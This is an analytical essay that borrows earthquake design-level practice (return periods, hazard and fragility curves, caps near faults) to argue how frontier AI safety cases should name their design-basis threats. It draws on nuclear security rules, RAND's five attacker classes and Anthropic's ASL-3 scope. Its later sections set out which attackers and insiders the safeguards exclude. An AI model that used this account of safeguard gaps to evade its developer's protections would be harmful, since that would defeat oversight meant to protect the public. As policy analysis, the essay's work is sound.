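# Choosing design-basis threats for frontier AI safeguards: what earthquake hazard practice offers

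## What a design level is, in earthquakes and in AI safeguards

A design level is the size of earthquake that a structure must withstand, or the size of attack that a safeguard must withstand. Earthquake engineers set design levels for buildings, bridges and dams. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice when they build safeguards against people who want to misuse or steal their models. No building or safeguard can withstand every conceivable earthquake or attack, so someone has to decide how much protection is enough.

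For most buildings in the United States, the law sets the design level. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide *Earthquake-Resistant Design Concepts* (2020) explains that state and local governments adopt building codes to set minimum acceptable requirements for design and construction. An engineer who meets these requirements has shown that the building can take a stated load, but has shown little about what happens above that load.

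Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, argues that engineers can't simply design for the worst case because there isn't one. Suppose a site has two faults nearby, one 10 km away that can produce a magnitude 6.5 earthquake and one 20 km away that can produce a magnitude 7.5. The nearer fault shakes short, stiff buildings harder and the farther one shakes tall, flexible buildings harder, so the "worst" earthquake depends on what stands on the site. Shaking also varies widely within a single earthquake, even at similar distances from the rupture. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments 1 to 3 km from the rupture recorded accelerations from 0.15 g to more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. If a cautious designer adds one standard deviation to the average prediction, about 16% of such motions will still be stronger. There is a physical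 limit, because rock eventually shatters, but it is too high to be useful in designing ordinary buildings. Engineers have acknowledged the lack of a usable maximum by changing the meaning of MCE from "maximum credible earthquake" to "maximum considered earthquake".

### One building at one site

Without a worst case to design for, the engineer needs to know the hazard, which is how often shaking of each strength will occur. Engineers express that strength on a single scale, called an intensity measure. A common choice is peak ground acceleration, the strongest acceleration of the ground itself. *Earthquake Hazards 201*, a set of technical answers from the US Geological Survey, calls it a good index for buildings of up to about seven storeys. Spectral acceleration, which approximates the motion of a building that sways at a given natural period, should track the demand on a structure more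 closely.

Baker's simplest example has one fault, 10 km from the site, that produces only magnitude 6.5 earthquakes, on average once a century. Half of those earthquakes shake the site harder than 0.38 g, so the yearly rate of exceeding 0.38 g is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. About 4.4% of the earthquakes exceed 1 g, which gives a yearly rate of 0.00044. Repeating this calculation for many values and plotting the results gives the hazard curve, which shows the yearly rate at which shaking exceeds each value of the intensity measure.

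Real sites have many faults, and the analyst adds up their rates. Baker adds a second fault, 20 km away, that produces a magnitude 7.5 earthquake once every 500 years on average. At 0.38 g, it contributes less than a quarter of the total rate. Above about 1.5 g, it contributes more than the first fault, although it ruptures only a fifth as often. Baker says it is typical for frequent small earthquakes to account for most of the weak shaking at a site and rare large ones for most of the strong shaking.

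OpenQuake's *Fragility Models* defines a fragility curve as the probability that a structure reaches or exceeds a given damage state at each value of the intensity measure. For illustration, suppose a building on the one-fault site has a 10% chance of collapse at 1 g and a 50% chance at 2 g; both probabilities are invented. The rates in the table follow from Baker's example, and the other values are calculated from those rates and the collapse probabilities.

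| Peak ground acceleration | Yearly rate of stronger shaking | Return period | Chance of stronger shaking in 50 years | Chance of collapse at this shaking (invented building) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 g | 0.005 | 200 years | 22% | 0.1% |
| 0.59 g | 0.0021 | 475 years | 10% | 1% |
| 1 g | 0.00044 | about 2,300 years | 2% | 10% |
| 2 g | 0.00002 | about 60,000 years | 0.1% | 50% |

Choosing a design level means choosing a row of the table. If the code requires 0.59 g, the engineer must show that the building withstands that level of shaking to the standard the code sets. As the last column shows, the building has a small chance of collapse even at the design level, and collapse does not become certain at 0.60 g. Hazard is a property of the site, fragility is a property of the building, and risk depends on both. FERC's *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2014), a draft guideline from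 the US regulator of hydroelectric dams, computes risk by combining the hazard curve with the dam's fragility and the consequences of its failure.

### Return periods

The return period in the third column is one divided by the yearly rate. Building codes more often state it as a probability over some number of years, and a short derivation shows how to convert one to the other.

Let T be the return period, so that the yearly rate is 1/T, and let t be the number of years of interest. Cut t into n very short slices. If exceedances arrive independently and at a steady rate, each slice has a chance of about t/(nT) of containing one. The chance that every slice is free of them is (1 − t/(nT)) multiplied by itself n times, and as n grows this approaches exp(−t/T). The chance of at least one exceedance is what remains:

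P = 1 − exp(−t/T)

Rearranging gives T = −t / ln(1 − P). With P = 10% and t = 50 years, T = 50/0.10536, or about 475 years. With P = 2% over the same period, T = 50/0.02020, or about 2,475 years. Both return periods appear throughout earthquake engineering, more because of the history of the codes than because of the formula.

The derivation assumes that events are independent and occur at a steady rate, which makes them a Poisson process. Baker reports that this assumption works well for most sites. It fails where a single fault dominates the hazard, tends to rupture at regular intervals, and has gone longer than its average interval without rupturing.

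Shaking above the 475-year level can happen in any year, because a return period is an average interval rather than a timetable. The chance of it happening at least once is 50% over about 329 years and 63%, or 1 − exp(−1), over 475 years. A building that stands for 50 years has a 10% chance of experiencing it. For comparison, *Different Probability Maps*, an archived page of advice on hazard maps, puts the chance of a "100-year flood" over the same 50 years at 39%.

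The return period also doesn't show how much stronger the rarer shaking is. The National Academies' *Performance-Based Seismic Bridge Design* (2013) compares long-period shaking at the 2,475-year and 475-year levels. The 2,475-year shaking is at most about 1.6 times as strong in California, but more than 5 times as strong in Memphis, Tennessee, and Charleston, South Carolina. Two bridges built to the same 475-year standard, one in California and one in Memphis, can therefore face very different loads in an earthquake that exceeds the design level.

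Shaking above the design level is improbable at any one site but routine across a country. If 100 towns each have a 475-year design level and are far enough apart that no earthquake strikes two of them, together they should see an exceedance about every 4.75 years. In *Which Earthquakes Are Expected to Exceed the Design Spectra?*, Iervolino, Giorgio and Cito show that in Italy, earthquakes that are frequent in the region as a whole are likely to exceed the design values near their epicentres. A particular building is protected because these earthquakes rarely strike close to it and because its design includes safety margins.

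*Observed ground motions that exceeded design response spectra* (Calderon and Baker, 2026) compares 15,111 recordings from the western United States with the design values for the recording sites. Of these, 170 exceeded the code's "design earthquake" for buildings of at least one natural period, and 42 exceeded the 2,475-year level. The excess often covered only a narrow band of periods, so it would not have affected many of the buildings at the site. Calderon and Baker could not turn these counts into yearly rates because they did not know how long each station had been running. The counts do show that shaking exceeds the design level more than occasionally, so an exceedance somewhere is weak evidence that the level was set wrongly.

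### Chance and ignorance

The numbers so far mix two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is natural variability, such as the same fault producing stronger shaking in one earthquake than in another. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. Baker's example assumes that the fault ruptures once a century, but at a real site someone has to estimate that rate and may get it wrong.

Suppose half of the geologists who study a fault think it ruptures every 100 years on average, and the other half think every 300. The fault has only one average rate, but they disagree about what it is. Shaking of 0.59 g has a return period of 475 years on the first view and 1,424 years on the second. An analyst handles the disagreement with a logic tree, which is a set of alternative models with a weight on each. Every branch yields its own hazard curve. With equal weights, the average rate of shaking above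 0.59 g is 0.0014 a year, a return period of about 712 years, which matches neither group's estimate. *A generalized framework for performance-based earthquake engineering* (2026) plots a median hazard curve for L'Aquila, in central Italy, with the 5th and 95th percentiles on either side. The gap between those percentiles reflects what seismologists do not know about ground motion there.

The distinction matters because research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but mostly cannot reduce aleatory variability. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US expert committee on seismic hazard wanted analysts to treat the two separately and show users the full spread of the epistemic part. However, *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses* points out that the line between them depends on how the analyst sets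 up the model. Scatter that looks random in a model with only magnitude and distance might partly disappear in a model that also tracked how the fault breaks.

### Safety cases and the attacks they cover

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, face two kinds of attack, misuse and theft. In misuse, someone gets the model to help with harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. In theft, someone copies the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The thief can then run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so developers protect the weights with access controls, secure hardware and checks on staff.

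Developers' policies tie the strength of these safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the policy requires stronger protection. A threshold describes how dangerous the model could be, but not who might attack it or how hard. The closest equivalent in a building code is probably the rule that a hospital must be stronger than a shed, which sorts buildings by the harm their failure would cause without specifying what earthquake they must withstand.

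The document that ought to connect the danger, the safeguard and the attacker is the safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. Buhl and colleagues divide one into four parts and sketch an AI example:

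- The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay below one in ten million.
- The arguments are the chain of claims that leads to the objectives, for instance that the model is too weak to cause such harm even if it tries.
- The evidence supports those claims, and could include test results, expert consultations and reports from outside testers who attack the model.
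- The scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, but warn that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries and known failure modes. AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and its risks change when it is later fine-tuned or used in a new setting.

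None of the four parts is labelled "attacker", but a safety case that relies on safeguards is incomplete until it specifies the attack they must withstand. The claim that a model's safeguards prevent misuse may be true of a curious teenager with one afternoon but false of ten specialists with six months and stolen accounts. Until the developer says which of these it means, a reviewer cannot check the claim, just as an inspector cannot check that a building is "earthquake-proof". This requirement is an inference from earthquake practice and from the idea of scope, though the sketch by Buhl and colleagues already goes some way towards it by including what is in effect a design level. Its scope allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for a stated amount of extra training. Once real progress uses up that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

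A safety objective stated as a probability, such as a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million, does not make a named attack unnecessary. To show that the chance is that low, the developer would need to know how often attacks of every strength occur and how likely each is to succeed. This amounts to a hazard curve and a fragility curve for attackers, which are much harder to produce than one named attack. A design level borrowed from building codes would not be enough on its own either. If attacks beyond that level came once in 475 years, meeting the objective would require that fewer than one in 20,000 of them end in catastrophe.

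In nuclear security, a design-basis threat is a written description of the attackers that protection must defeat, including their numbers, skills, tools and inside help. It serves the same purpose as a value such as 0.59 g in a building design. It has to be a description because one number cannot capture all the ways attackers differ. A developer could use an intensity measure such as hours of skilled attack, which may work well enough for testing misuse safeguards, but it would capture little of the threat from an employee who already has access to the weights. A developer may therefore need one design-basis threat for misuse and another for theft, just as neither of Baker's two faults was the worst for every building.

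The comparison with 100 towns applies less well to AI safeguards. Shaking beyond the design level damages the buildings near one fault, but a thief who copies a model's weights once can run them anywhere. For theft, the probability that matters is therefore the chance that anyone succeeds even once, against any copy.

Several kinds of evidence can help set the design level. Building codes, nuclear regulations and AI companies' policies show what is already required. Calculations link a design level to a failure rate if the necessary curves are available. The hazard curve comes from records of past earthquakes or attacks, and from expert judgement where records are lacking. Tests measure how much attack a safeguard withstands before it fails, and case reports describe what happened at real sites when the load exceeded the design level.

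## Written rules: how earthquake codes chose their return periods

The earliest earthquake codes contained no return periods. *Seismic Hazard with Deterministic Maximum Limits* (Bradley, 2025) recounts that codes written between 1909 and the 1930s set the design load as a fixed fraction of the building's weight. If the fraction was a tenth, a 1,000-tonne building had to resist a sideways force equal to the weight of 100 tonnes. The people who chose these fractions relied mostly on precedent because they had no recordings of how buildings respond to earthquakes and no way to model it. Some codes began to attach return periods to their loads in the 1960s, but Bradley finds the technical basis for those numbers far from clear. Around the end of that decade, the engineers Allin Cornell and Luis Esteva published the method for calculating a hazard curve. Mexico had a national map based on it in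 1970, and the United States followed in 1976.

### Where 475 years came from

Algermissen and Perkins produced the American map for the US Geological Survey in *A Probabilistic Estimate of Maximum Acceleration in Rock* (1976). Earlier US maps had mostly shown how severe the shaking or damage might be, but not how often to expect it. The new map showed the acceleration that shaking at each place had a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years, which corresponds to a return period of 475 years.

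They justified 10% in 50 years in one sentence, saying that this probability "seems reasonable" for structures that should stay operable after a large earthquake, and that it generally gave more cautious design values than engineers were then using. They did not derive the probability from a number of deaths or a cost. They also tried to avoid the term "return period", because many people took a 475-year return period to mean that nothing would happen for 475 years.

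A committee turned the map into a design rule. In the late 1970s the Applied Technology Council, an engineering body, invited thirteen seismologists to smooth the map's contours using their regional knowledge, according to USGS. FEMA's *NEHRP Recommended Provisions for the Development of Seismic Regulations for New Buildings* (1986), which took over the council's work, explains in its commentary that the committee first settled on a suitable level of shaking for the most earthquake-prone parts of California. That level agreed reasonably well with the 1976 map at the California border, so the committee used the map as a guide for the rest of the country. The 10% probability therefore described a level the committee had already picked. *Different Probability Maps* gives a similar history, in which 10% in 50 years seemed to match the values that Californian engineers were already using in the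 1970s.

The precision of "475 years" is also misleading. After the smoothing, the committee believed that the true chance of exceeding its design values in 50 years was between 10% and 20%, a return period of about 225 to 475 years. FEMA calls the 50-year interval "a rather arbitrary convenience". In the most hazardous parts of California, where the 1976 map had contours of 0.6 g, the committee capped the values at 0.4 g. Its reasons were partly physical, such as doubt that dense soil could transmit stronger shaking, and partly practical, such as the argument that requiring more than 0.4 g would not really make buildings more resistant. The commentary attributes the cap partly to "judgment and compromise".

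None of this makes the 475-year level a bad choice. The committee had to balance the risk of strong shaking against the cost of designing for it, and it said openly that this took political wisdom as well as science. Older zoning maps reflected the strongest shaking on record at each place, however rare, whereas the new rule aimed for roughly the same probability everywhere that shaking would exceed the design level. The committee conceded that people care about the probability of collapse and casualties, and that equal chances of strong shaking do not guarantee equal chances of collapse.

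### 2,475 years and the two-thirds factor

The weakness mattered most in the eastern and central United States, where strong earthquakes are rare but can be far larger than any in the previous few centuries. Critics said that 10% in 50 years gave too little protection there. In 1997 the national provisions moved to shaking with a 2% chance of exceedance in 50 years, a return period of 2,475 years, and called it the maximum considered earthquake. *Probabilistic earthquake acceleration and velocity maps* (Algermissen and Perkins, 1990) had already mapped shaking at nearly the same level, a 10% chance of exceedance in 250 years.

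Requiring every building to meet its usual standard of performance at the 2,475-year level would have raised design forces steeply, even in California. *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States* (Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues, 2007) explains that the committee avoided this by changing the goal along with the return period, from protecting lives at the design level to preventing collapse in the maximum considered earthquake. Engineers judged from experience that a building designed to the code could take at least 1.5 times its design shaking before it collapsed. A building with that margin should therefore remain standing in the maximum considered earthquake if it is designed for 1/1.5, or two-thirds, of that earthquake's shaking.

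The effect varied greatly between cities. *Alternate Procedure for Development of Risk-Targeted Seismic Hazard* (Kehoe and Freeman, 2020) lists the 475-year and 2,475-year peak ground accelerations for nine cities. The last two columns below are derived from these figures and leave out the caps that apply near some faults.

| City | 475-year shaking | 2,475-year shaking | Two-thirds of the 2,475-year value | Increase over the 475-year value |
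|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.40 g | 0.68 g | 0.45 g | 13% |
| Seattle | 0.28 g | 0.52 g | 0.35 g | 26% |
| Los Angeles | 0.43 g | 0.85 g | 0.57 g | 32% |
| St. Louis | 0.10 g | 0.27 g | 0.18 g | 79% |
| Charleston | 0.15 g | 0.74 g | 0.49 g | 220% |

San Francisco's design value hardly moves, while Charleston's more than triples. Paret, Searer and colleagues (2020) object to this result in *Resetting the Economics of Seismic Strengthening in Areas of Lower Seismicity*. They looked up the return periods of the reduced design values in the more recent US standard and found about 380 years in Oakland, 730 in Seattle, 960 in Memphis and 1,270 in New York. Cities with lower seismic hazard must therefore design for rarer shaking. Paret and colleagues found no published justification for this pattern and suspect it was an accidental result of trying to keep California's design forces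 unchanged.

They may be right about how it happened, but unequal return periods do not mean unequal protection. As the return period lengthens, shaking strengthens much more in Charleston than in San Francisco, so a Charleston building must be designed for rarer shaking to have the same chance of surviving. Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues report that the two-thirds rule made the probability of collapse more even across the country than it was under the old 475-year rule.

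The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. Structure magazine's *Reconsidering Costs in Areas of Lower Seismicity* estimates that a $20 million office building would suffer an average of $575,000 in earthquake damage over 20 years in Oakland, and at most $12,000 in New York. Strengthening an existing building can cost millions. The damage estimates count physical damage but not deaths, so they aren't enough to decide how safe a building should be, but they show that the same level of safety is much better value in Oakland than in New York.

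### Choosing 1% in 50 years

By 2007 researchers could estimate the probability of collapse directly by combining each site's hazard curve with a fragility curve. Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues compared a site near San Francisco with one near Memphis. The 2,475-year shaking was similar at both, 1.38 g and 1.29 g on the scale for short buildings, but a building that met the code had a 1.1% chance of collapse in 50 years near San Francisco and 0.7% near Memphis. Elsewhere in the country the estimates differed by almost a factor of four. The 1.5 margin is uncertain, so some buildings collapse in shaking weaker than the 2,475-year level, and such shaking is more common near San Francisco.

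They proposed to fix the probability of collapse instead, at 1% in 50 years, and to let the design level vary. They chose 1% mainly because it was roughly the average for buildings in the western states under the existing code, though it was also a round number between the two examples. As in the 1970s, the target came from existing western practice. Eastern buildings tended to have a lower chance of collapse, so using the eastern average would have raised many western design levels.

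Using the western average as the target raised the value near San Francisco slightly, to 1.44 g, and lowered the one near Memphis by about a fifth, to 1.04 g. Reductions reached about 30% near Charleston, on the Oregon coast and in the New Madrid zone, the source of the largest earthquakes in the central United States. The change was under 15% almost everywhere else. The new target entered the national provisions in 2009 and the International Building Code in 2012.

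The 1% figure is theoretical because it holds only if the structure performs exactly as the generic fragility curve assumes (Spillatura, 2024). Stating it was still useful. *Thoughts on Building Seismic Performance Objectives*, an article in Structure magazine, argues that codes change when the benefits of a change outweigh its costs, and that an explicit probability of collapse lets people make that case in numbers.

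A person's risk of dying in a building collapse depends on both the probability that the building collapses and the probability that the collapse kills them. A one per cent chance of collapse in 50 years is about 0.0002 a year. If a collapse killed one occupant in ten (an invented figure), someone who never left the building would have about a 2 in 100,000 chance of dying this way each year. Whether that is too high depends on how much risk people are willing to bear. Kakoty (2025), in *Earthquake Risk Tolerance for Building Codes*, compares the limits that regulators around the world place on this yearly risk of death and reports large differences between regions. Kakoty argues for separate tiers of acceptable and tolerable risk. Acceptable risk usually means risk that needs no further reduction, while tolerable risk is risk that people bear because reducing it would cost too much.

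New Zealand has taken a different approach from the United States. *Fatality Risk Assessment* (Hulsey, 2024) describes how a working group provisionally chose shaking with a yearly chance of 1 in 500, then checked whether the resulting risk of death was tolerable. For ordinary buildings, that risk was typically between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year. Hulsey explains that the group did not aim for a single risk value because it wanted to examine the spread of risk across many buildings and let other considerations influence the design level. In Europe, the Eurocode 8 standard has likewise stated its requirements as return periods of shaking, while researchers such as Spillatura work on risk-targeted alternatives.

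### Rarer earthquakes for more dangerous failures

Codes set stricter requirements for structures whose failure would do more harm. New Zealand does this by lengthening the return period, and nuclear engineers use even longer ones.

| Structure | Yearly chance of shaking above the design level | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary building, New Zealand | 1 in 500 | 10% |
| Building with many occupants, New Zealand | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
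| Building of high importance, such as an emergency hospital, New Zealand | 1 in 2,500 | 2% |
| Nuclear facility, United States | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

Hulsey, Elwood and colleagues (2025) note that moving a crowded building up a category has the same effect as lowering the tolerable risk of death for each occupant. A category therefore reflects a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, even when the code presents it as a type of building.

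The nuclear figure goes back at least to the 1976 report, in which Algermissen and Perkins suggested that nuclear plants might need a level of shaking with no more than a 0.5% chance of exceedance in 50 years. Under the 2005 American standard for nuclear facilities, designers can start from shaking with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and adjust the design until the yearly chance of failure is about 1 in 100,000. Algermissen and Perkins considered only very small risks tolerable for earth dams, as for reactors, but gave no figure for dams. New Zealand's dam guidelines call for both a probabilistic study of the site and a study of specific earthquake scenarios.

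The shaking a structure must withstand increases more slowly than the return period. Outside California, by Algermissen and Perkins's rough rule, shaking doubles when the return period becomes five times as long. Lengthening the return period from 500 to 10,000 years, a factor of 20, therefore makes the shaking about 3.6 times as strong.

### The dispute over caps near faults

Close to a very active fault, the 2,475-year shaking can be far stronger than the fault usually produces. Bradley gives the example of a fault that ruptures every 500 years and accounts for 30% of the hazard at a site. Only about 6% of its ruptures shake the site harder than the 2,475-year level, so that level is the 94th percentile of the shaking the fault causes there. If the fault ruptured every 5,000 years and still accounted for 30% of the hazard, the 2,475-year level would be the 39th percentile, weaker than the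 shaking from a typical rupture.

Some engineers consider the 94th percentile unrealistic, and since 1997 US codes have capped the probabilistic value. Engineers estimate the shaking that a large earthquake on a known fault would cause at the site, and use that estimate if it is lower than the probabilistic one. The cap was at first 1.5 times the median estimate and is now the 84th percentile. Its defenders argue that engineers can readily identify the faults that matter and estimate the size of their earthquakes, and that a building designed for the 84th percentile will avoid catastrophe. The cap also prevented a drastic change in design values in coastal California, which the 1997 commentary cites as an advantage.

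Bradley disputes each of the technical claims. Three earthquakes in 2010 and 2011 shook Christchurch beyond its 500-year design level, and none was on a fault that the hazard model had explicitly included. Earthquakes on New Zealand's Alpine Fault could range from about magnitude 6.6 to 8.55, so no single size represents them. The choice of percentile is arbitrary and greatly changes the estimated shaking. At Otira, beside the Alpine Fault, the estimated peak acceleration is 0.75 g at the 50th percentile, 1.22 g at the 84th and 1.99 g at the 98th.

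*A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping* (Luco, Liu and Rukstales, 2017) calculates that where the American caps apply, the chance of collapse in 50 years is typically 2–3% and reaches 9.5%, against the 1% target elsewhere. These areas are home to 11 to 12 million people. Along parts of the San Andreas Fault, the return period of the maximum considered earthquake falls to 181 years. In New Zealand's 2004 standard, the cap reduced the design level only for the most important buildings, in some of the most hazardous parts of the country.

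The 2017 paper proposes replacing the caps with a target that explicitly rises with the hazard, up to a 3% chance of collapse. Design values would stay within 20% of existing ones for more than 90% of people in capped areas. Bradley would drop the caps and keep the return period, arguing that higher design loads add little to construction costs. New Zealand's 2024 draft does the same, while the 2022 American standard keeps its caps.

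Much of the disagreement is about construction costs. If Bradley is right about them, the caps save little money. If stronger buildings near faults are expensive, accepting more risk there could be reasonable, but a cap hides how much more. The 2017 proposal is better here because it would let a city council see the extra risk before accepting it.

### Stating the choice in an AI safety case

None of these documents deals with AI, so any lesson for AI is an inference. Developers cannot reuse the return periods, because the 475-year level came from Californian building practice and no one has a hazard curve for attackers from which to read a return period.

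AI developers can borrow the practice of stating policy choices explicitly. A developer who says that a safeguard must withstand one skilled person working for a month has decided how much risk other people will bear. The 1986 commentary lists its policy decisions separately from the science. A safety case could do the same by recording who chose the design-basis threat, which stronger attackers they considered, and why they didn't require the safeguard to withstand them. A reviewer could then accept the test results and still reject the threat level.

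The 475-year and 1% figures both started from what existing buildings already achieved. Taking the same approach with AI safeguards is risky, because a developer could define its attacker as the strongest one that its current safeguards can stop. Structural engineers had seen many of their buildings go through earthquakes, but AI safeguards have a much shorter history, so current practice is weaker evidence of what is adequate.

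The threat level should also rise with the harm at stake, just as nuclear plants are designed for stronger shaking than ordinary buildings. A model that could help someone kill thousands of people needs safeguards against a more capable attacker than a model that could only help with petty fraud. In an AI policy, safeguards at a higher tier would have to withstand more attackers, or attackers with more time, money or inside help. Developers have no equivalent of the rule that shaking doubles when the return period grows fivefold, so they can't say how much rarer the stronger attacker is and will have to use judgement to space the tiers.

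Some developers may leave out the best-resourced attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, because stopping them would cost too much. This amounts to a cap, which may be defensible. But the developer cannot calculate the remaining risk the way Luco, Liu and Rukstales did for the San Andreas Fault, so it should name the excluded attackers and describe the harm they could do.

Officials who adopt a building code accept a risk on residents' behalf, and residents can vote them out. People exposed to the misuse or theft of an AI model have no similar power over a company that sets its own design-basis threat. This is a good reason for a public authority to set or approve the design-basis threat, at least for models whose misuse could kill many people.

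## Written rules: the attackers that nuclear security and AI policies name

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines the design-basis threat in its 2011 recommendations on physical protection. The definition covers insiders and outsiders who might try to steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. Operators design and test their protection against these adversaries. Neither the IAEA definition nor the American rule includes a return period.

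That rule, section 73.1 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations (10 CFR 73.1), requires the owner of a nuclear power plant to plan for a determined, violent assault by attackers who can split into groups and enter at several points. The assumed attackers have military skills, are willing to kill and to die, and know which equipment to destroy. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers. Someone inside the plant may help them by passing on information, disabling alarms or joining the attack. The owner must also plan for vehicle bombs that arrive by land or water, an insider, and a cyberattack.

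*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes the threat by the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The public text of the rule omits the number, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps in restricted documents because an attacker who knew the limit could bring more people.

A threat of this kind is more like the caps near active faults than like the 475-year level, because the nuclear rule specifies a particular attack without an estimate of how often anyone will attempt it.

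The design-basis threat also has an upper limit. Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses owners from defending against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or someone else. The Congressional Research Service (2008) links this exemption to a fear that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. IAEA guidance similarly makes the state responsible for threats larger than those operators must defeat, though this does not guarantee that the army or police could reach the plant in time.

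### The dispute over industry influence

The Commission enlarged the design-basis threat in April 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so plants had to defend against a larger attack. Trained staff had studied what terrorists had shown they could do and recommended changes, a process that GAO called "generally logical and well-defined".

The final threat differed from the staff's original recommendations, and GAO criticized how the changes were made. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), GAO thought the process made the changes appear to reflect what the nuclear industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against. Outsiders had no criteria for checking why the Commission had departed from its staff's advice.

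Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that the Commission let the industry lobby its security staff for lower standards (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*). GAO was more cautious, describing an appearance of influence.

It is reasonable to ask what a private guard force can realistically do. The committee that capped Californian design values at 0.4 g also considered practicality, but it recorded that the cap was partly a compromise. GAO wanted a similar record from the Commission and recommended explicit criteria for changing the threat. The Commission responded by separating threat assessment from the review of industry's views. According to GAO, the threat assessment staff now give senior managers an initial assessment before they have any responsibility for collecting those views, which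 another branch evaluates first. This should keep cost out of the estimate of what attackers can do. The commissioners can still choose a lower level afterwards, but the gap between the assessment and their choice is easier to see.

In 2005, Congress passed a law requiring the Commission to consider 12 factors when it revised the design-basis threat, including modern weapons, large explosive devices and attackers with detailed knowledge of how a plant works. The law also required a mock attack on each plant every three years, in which an outside team tries to reach and damage vital equipment. The mock attack is based on the same design-basis threat that the plant's defenses are designed to meet.

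In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to rewrite its security rules. Its stated aim, in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), is to reduce the burden of regulation where appropriate while keeping "reasonable assurance" of security. Its press release, *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, describes a shift from prescriptive requirements to a performance-based framework that addresses "credible" risks. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that plant owners could dramatically weaken their protection, and argues that the real purpose is to save them money.

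A shift from prescriptive to performance-based rules would make the description of the attacker matter more. Prescriptive rules require a plant to have certain fences and guards whatever anyone believes about terrorists, while performance-based rules require only enough protection to defeat the attacker they describe. The people who decide which threats are credible would therefore also decide how much protection the plant must have.

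### RAND's five classes of attacker

AI developers have taken much of their vocabulary for attackers from one report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), written for the research organisation RAND. The report sorts attackers into five classes, with rough limits, according to the operation they could mount.

| Class | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
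| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional who looks for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agency, routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top state cyber agency, highest-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Each class has a matching security level. A developer at Security Level 3 (SL3) can probably stop attackers of class 3 and below, but should not expect to stop class 4.

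The scale works somewhat like an intensity measure, because it ranks attacks by people, time and money. But budgets grow by a factor of 10 or 100 from one class to the next, so a developer that barely meets SL3 may be far from meeting SL4. Insiders also fit the scale badly, and placing them alongside a ten-person syndicate required judgement.

The RAND report provides classes of attackers, which would form the horizontal axis of a hazard curve, but not the yearly rate at which each class targets AI developers, which would form the vertical axis.

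### Who counts as an attacker under ASL-3

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes particular groups in more detail. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3 applies in full to a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One half of ASL-3 deals with misuse and the other with theft.

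For theft, the policy lists the attackers that Anthropic's security must withstand: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It leaves out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also leaves out about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks using previously unknown software flaws.

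The nuclear regulator does not expect a reactor's owner to stop a foreign army, because that is the government's job, whereas Anthropic excludes foreign intelligence services because it believes a model at this level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for a state with its own weapons scientists. But Anthropic's policy does not make anyone else responsible for stopping these attackers, so if its view is wrong, nobody has that job.

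The misuse half specifies its attacker less fully. To judge whether a model has reached the threshold, Anthropic imagines someone with funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise, and compares what that person could do using the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023. This defines the attacker's knowledge of biology but not their skill at defeating safeguards. The policy requires only that people with "realistic access levels and resources" be highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently. Anthropic says in a footnote that it has not fixed the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark for testing this. Two reviewers could therefore accept the policy and still disagree tenfold about how many hours of skilled attack the safeguards must survive.

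### The May 2025 amendment

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders ASL-3 covers. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

The definition of a "sophisticated" insider depends mostly on access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A "basic" insider is an employee who has no such access and cannot request it. Among employees, the amended standard therefore covers only those who would have to break into these systems.

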